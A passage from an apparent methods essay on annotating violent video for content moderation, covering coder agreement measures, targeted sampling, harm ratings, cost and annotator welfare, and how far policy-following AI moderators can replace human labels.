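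The unit of annotation has to be larger than one message. A user might ask for a story about a poisoner and then, still within the story, ask which real poison the character should buy and how much to use. Both messages concern a fictional victim, but someone could use the answer to poison a real person. Annotators would need to see the whole conversation and record, in a separate field, whether the chatbot's reply contains usable instructions.

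### Marking units and testing fields

In *Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models*, Flathers, Smith and colleagues (2026) applied content analysis to AI-generated video. They prompted Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, with the single word "Depression" 100 times, half through the consumer app and half through the developer interface. Of the app's videos, 78 per cent moved towards recovery, compared with 14 per cent of those from the developer interface.

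Two coders independently watched every video three times, first without pausing, then to enter codes with start and end times, and finally to check their work. Under their guide, they were to record that a person was lying in bed, for example, but not that the person was exhausted unless the video made this explicit.

To compare timings, the researchers used intersection over union, the number of seconds both coders marked divided by the number at least one marked. If one coder marks a fight from second 10 to 20 and another from 12 to 22, they share 8 seconds out of 12, for a score of 0.67. The Sora coders scored 0.84 for settings. A violence project could have two people independently mark the acts in a sample of clips, publish this score, and then give all annotators one agreed list of acts.

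Agreement on the Sora fields, measured by kappa, was .94 for whether a person was alone, .89 for posture and .69 for the direction of the story. The researchers excluded race or ethnicity (.53), facial expression (.49) and apparent social class (.20). Agreement on facial expression was only .49 even after they had merged ten expressions into three broad groups.

They calculated these figures after both coders had finished all 100 videos. A pilot on a small sample would probably have exposed the worst fields sooner. Pain is an obvious field to test early in a violence scheme, because coders' agreement on it was among the lowest in the American study. If annotators confuse "mild" with "moderate" but agree on whether there is any pain, a team can merge the levels. If they disagree on whether there is any pain, the team should rewrite the definition or drop the field.

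Agreement can also be low because one coder tags more thoroughly than another, as happened with common objects such as beds (kappa = .44) and windows (kappa = .47). The study reports 114 beds and 148 windows based on the more thorough coder's data, and the other coder's totals would probably have been lower. A fixed checklist that requires a "yes" or "no" for each object would reduce this problem.

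### Finding enough rare cases

A random sample may contain too few violent clips to test a classifier. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, annotators judged only 2.7 per cent of 1,000 random Bluesky posts unsafe. The researchers also chose 1,000 unlabelled posts that closely resembled ones Bluesky had already labelled, and annotators judged 34.6 per cent of these unsafe. Targeted sampling found nearly 13 times as many unsafe posts in a sample of the same size.

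A team can use a targeted sample to estimate how common harm is only if it knows how likely each item was to be chosen. Suppose a rough search divides 10,000 clips into 500 that look violent and 9,500 that do not. Annotators review half of the first group and find 100 violent clips. They review one in twenty of the second and find 5. The estimated total is (100 × 2) + (5 × 20) = 300, or 3 per cent of all clips. Dividing the 105 violent clips found by the 725 reviewed would overstate the rate at 14 per cent. The team needs to review some of the clips that look harmless, because that group contains a third of the estimated total.

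### Harmful to whom?

Annotators who rate harm directly need to know who might be harmed. In *The Body as Status*, Curry, Chu and colleagues (2026) asked sixteen experts, including clinical psychologists and social workers, to rate TikTok fitness videos from 1 (not harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful), imagining an impressionable young man as the viewer. Two experts rated each of the 2,210 videos.

This instruction is much clearer than asking whether a video is "harmful". But 13 of the 16 experts were women, and the study does not compare their ratings with the reactions of young men. A violence project could also specify a viewer, such as a six-year-old watching alone, and check a sample of ratings with parents or child psychologists.

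The experts' ratings agreed only moderately, with an intraclass correlation of .413 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. In 69.4 per cent of pairs, the two scores were within one point of each other, but two people picking scores from 1 to 5 at random would be that close 52 per cent of the time.

The researchers kept the harm rating separate from the description of the bodies, which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted by muscularity. The mean harm rating rose from 2.34 for average bodies to 3.01 for bodybuilders. Because different judges supplied the two measurements, this result can't come from one person inferring the second answer from the first. A violence project could likewise have different judges rate justification and harm.

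### Settling disagreements or keeping them

Curry and colleagues had pairs of experts discuss disagreements about a video's category, but averaged the experts' harm ratings. They calculated kappa values for the main categories (.78 to .94) after the discussions, so these values don't measure how often the experts agreed independently.

The best argument for settling disagreements between annotators is that many of them come from mistakes. If one annotator missed a flash of blood, keeping the "no blood" label as a second opinion preserves an error. Discussion can also expose an ambiguous rule, which the team can then fix. And a platform needs a single answer for each clip.

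The best reason to keep disagreements in the data is that people may understand the same scene differently, as the younger and older viewers in New Zealand did. A single agreed label hides these differences, and so does an average. If two experts both give one video a harm score of 3, but give another video scores of 1 and 5, both videos average 3 even though the experts disagreed about the second.

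Disagreement can also show where a policy is unclear. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* had two AI models cite the rules behind their decisions on Bluesky posts. The rules they cited were more similar when the models reached the same decision (a rank correlation of .82) than when they disagreed (.58). When one model called a post rude and the other called it safe, the one that called it rude more often cited the definition of rudeness, while the other more often cited the exceptions. The cited rules may not be what led to a model's decision, but this pattern suggests that the disagreements were more than random errors.

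Two answers per item are too few to measure how divided an audience is. If 30 per cent of viewers would call a shooting justified, two randomly chosen annotators would disagree 42 per cent of the time and both say "no" 49 per cent of the time. Neither result is enough to estimate the 30 per cent. With 20 annotators, the number Balagopalan and colleagues used for each item, the estimate would typically be within about ten percentage points of the true share.

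A sensible compromise is for annotators to settle disagreements about start times, weapons and visible blood by checking the video again, but for the dataset to keep every original answer about justification, humour and harm, even if it also supplies a final label. Two annotators could label most clips, and a larger group could judge a few hundred clips on which people are likely to differ.

### Cost and welfare

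The record for the robbery clip has 36 entries, with ten for each of three acts and six for the scene, the film and the post together. If an annotator spends six minutes watching and pausing and 15 seconds on each entry, the clip takes 15 minutes. The estimate below is based on a cost of $25 an hour, 5,000 similar clips and ten annotators who each train for 60 hours, which is about as long as the coders Hwang describes were trained.

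| Work | Time per clip | Cost per clip |
|---|---|---|
| Two annotators complete the record | 30 minutes | $12.50 |
| A third person spends 10 minutes on one clip in five | 2 minutes | $0.83 |
| Training, spread over all clips | 7.2 minutes | $3.00 |
| Total | 39.2 minutes | $16.33 |

The whole dataset would cost about $82,000. Two yes-or-no labels from people who watch the clip once would cost about a dollar per clip, not counting training. If 20 people completed the full record, their time alone would cost $125 per clip, but 20 direct answers to one policy question would cost about $10. Experts such as the clinicians in the TikTok study would probably cost more than $25 an hour.

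The full record also exposes annotators to more disturbing material. If two people each watch a clip three times, they view the violence six times in total, compared with twice for the yes-or-no label. Wallach and colleagues warn that long training and too many pilots can burn annotators out. They also name low pay and a lack of support with distressing text as ethical problems, but do not test remedies.

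A project could have one person mark clips with extreme gore or sexual violence, so that others can refuse them without losing pay. Paid breaks and access to counselling belong in the budget from the start. Blurring or muting a clip might make it easier to watch, but an annotator could then miss a wound or scream that the record is supposed to include.

### If a model can read the policy

Developers may object that capable models make this work unnecessary. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026), for example, describes a small model that accepts a custom policy in ordinary language. A company that wants to block unpunished violence by heroes could state that rule in the policy.

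The Bluesky study supports this objection. General-purpose models given Bluesky's policy did much better on random posts than Bluesky's own moderation system, with a best F1 score of 0.60 against 0.22. Detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts the models flagged, bringing it closer to the annotators' rate. The best results with examples of past decisions were almost identical to the best with written rules, so a developer may not need a large labelled collection to guide a model. A run over all 4,000 posts cost between $17 and $63 with the commercial models, or about a cent per post, though the posts contained text and images, not video.

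But the researchers could calculate those scores only because people had labelled the posts. When both models were given the same full policy, annotators judged 55 per cent of the posts that Gemini 3.5 flagged in the random sample to be unsafe, compared with 31 per cent for GPT-5.6. Without human labels, a developer would have had no way to choose between two confident models. These figures are rough because the random sample contained only about 27 unsafe posts.

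A model that works under one policy may fail under another. Song and colleagues scored models on whether they changed their decision about an image when a new policy required it. GPT-5.4 scored 45.5 out of 100 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 50.6. Newer models may do better, but developers would still need to test them on items whose correct label changes with the policy.

Models could draft the records. Song and colleagues had three models fill in about 53 fields for each of 8,973 images, and all three agreed on 97.5 per cent of the entries. Agreement that high would be easy to reach if most of the features were absent from most images, and models can also share mistakes. People therefore need to check a sample, including fields that all the models left empty.

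A company with one stable policy needs only direct policy labels to measure how often a model is wrong, and these cost much less than full records. Full records are useful when the company wants to know why the model is wrong or expects its policy to change. If a model wrongly blocks clips on the teenagers' site, for example, the company could use the records to check whether most of those clips contain guns, jokes or justified violence. It wouldn't need records for all the training data. On the same assumptions, four annotators could produce 500 records for testing for about $12,700, nearly half of which would be spent on training the annotators.
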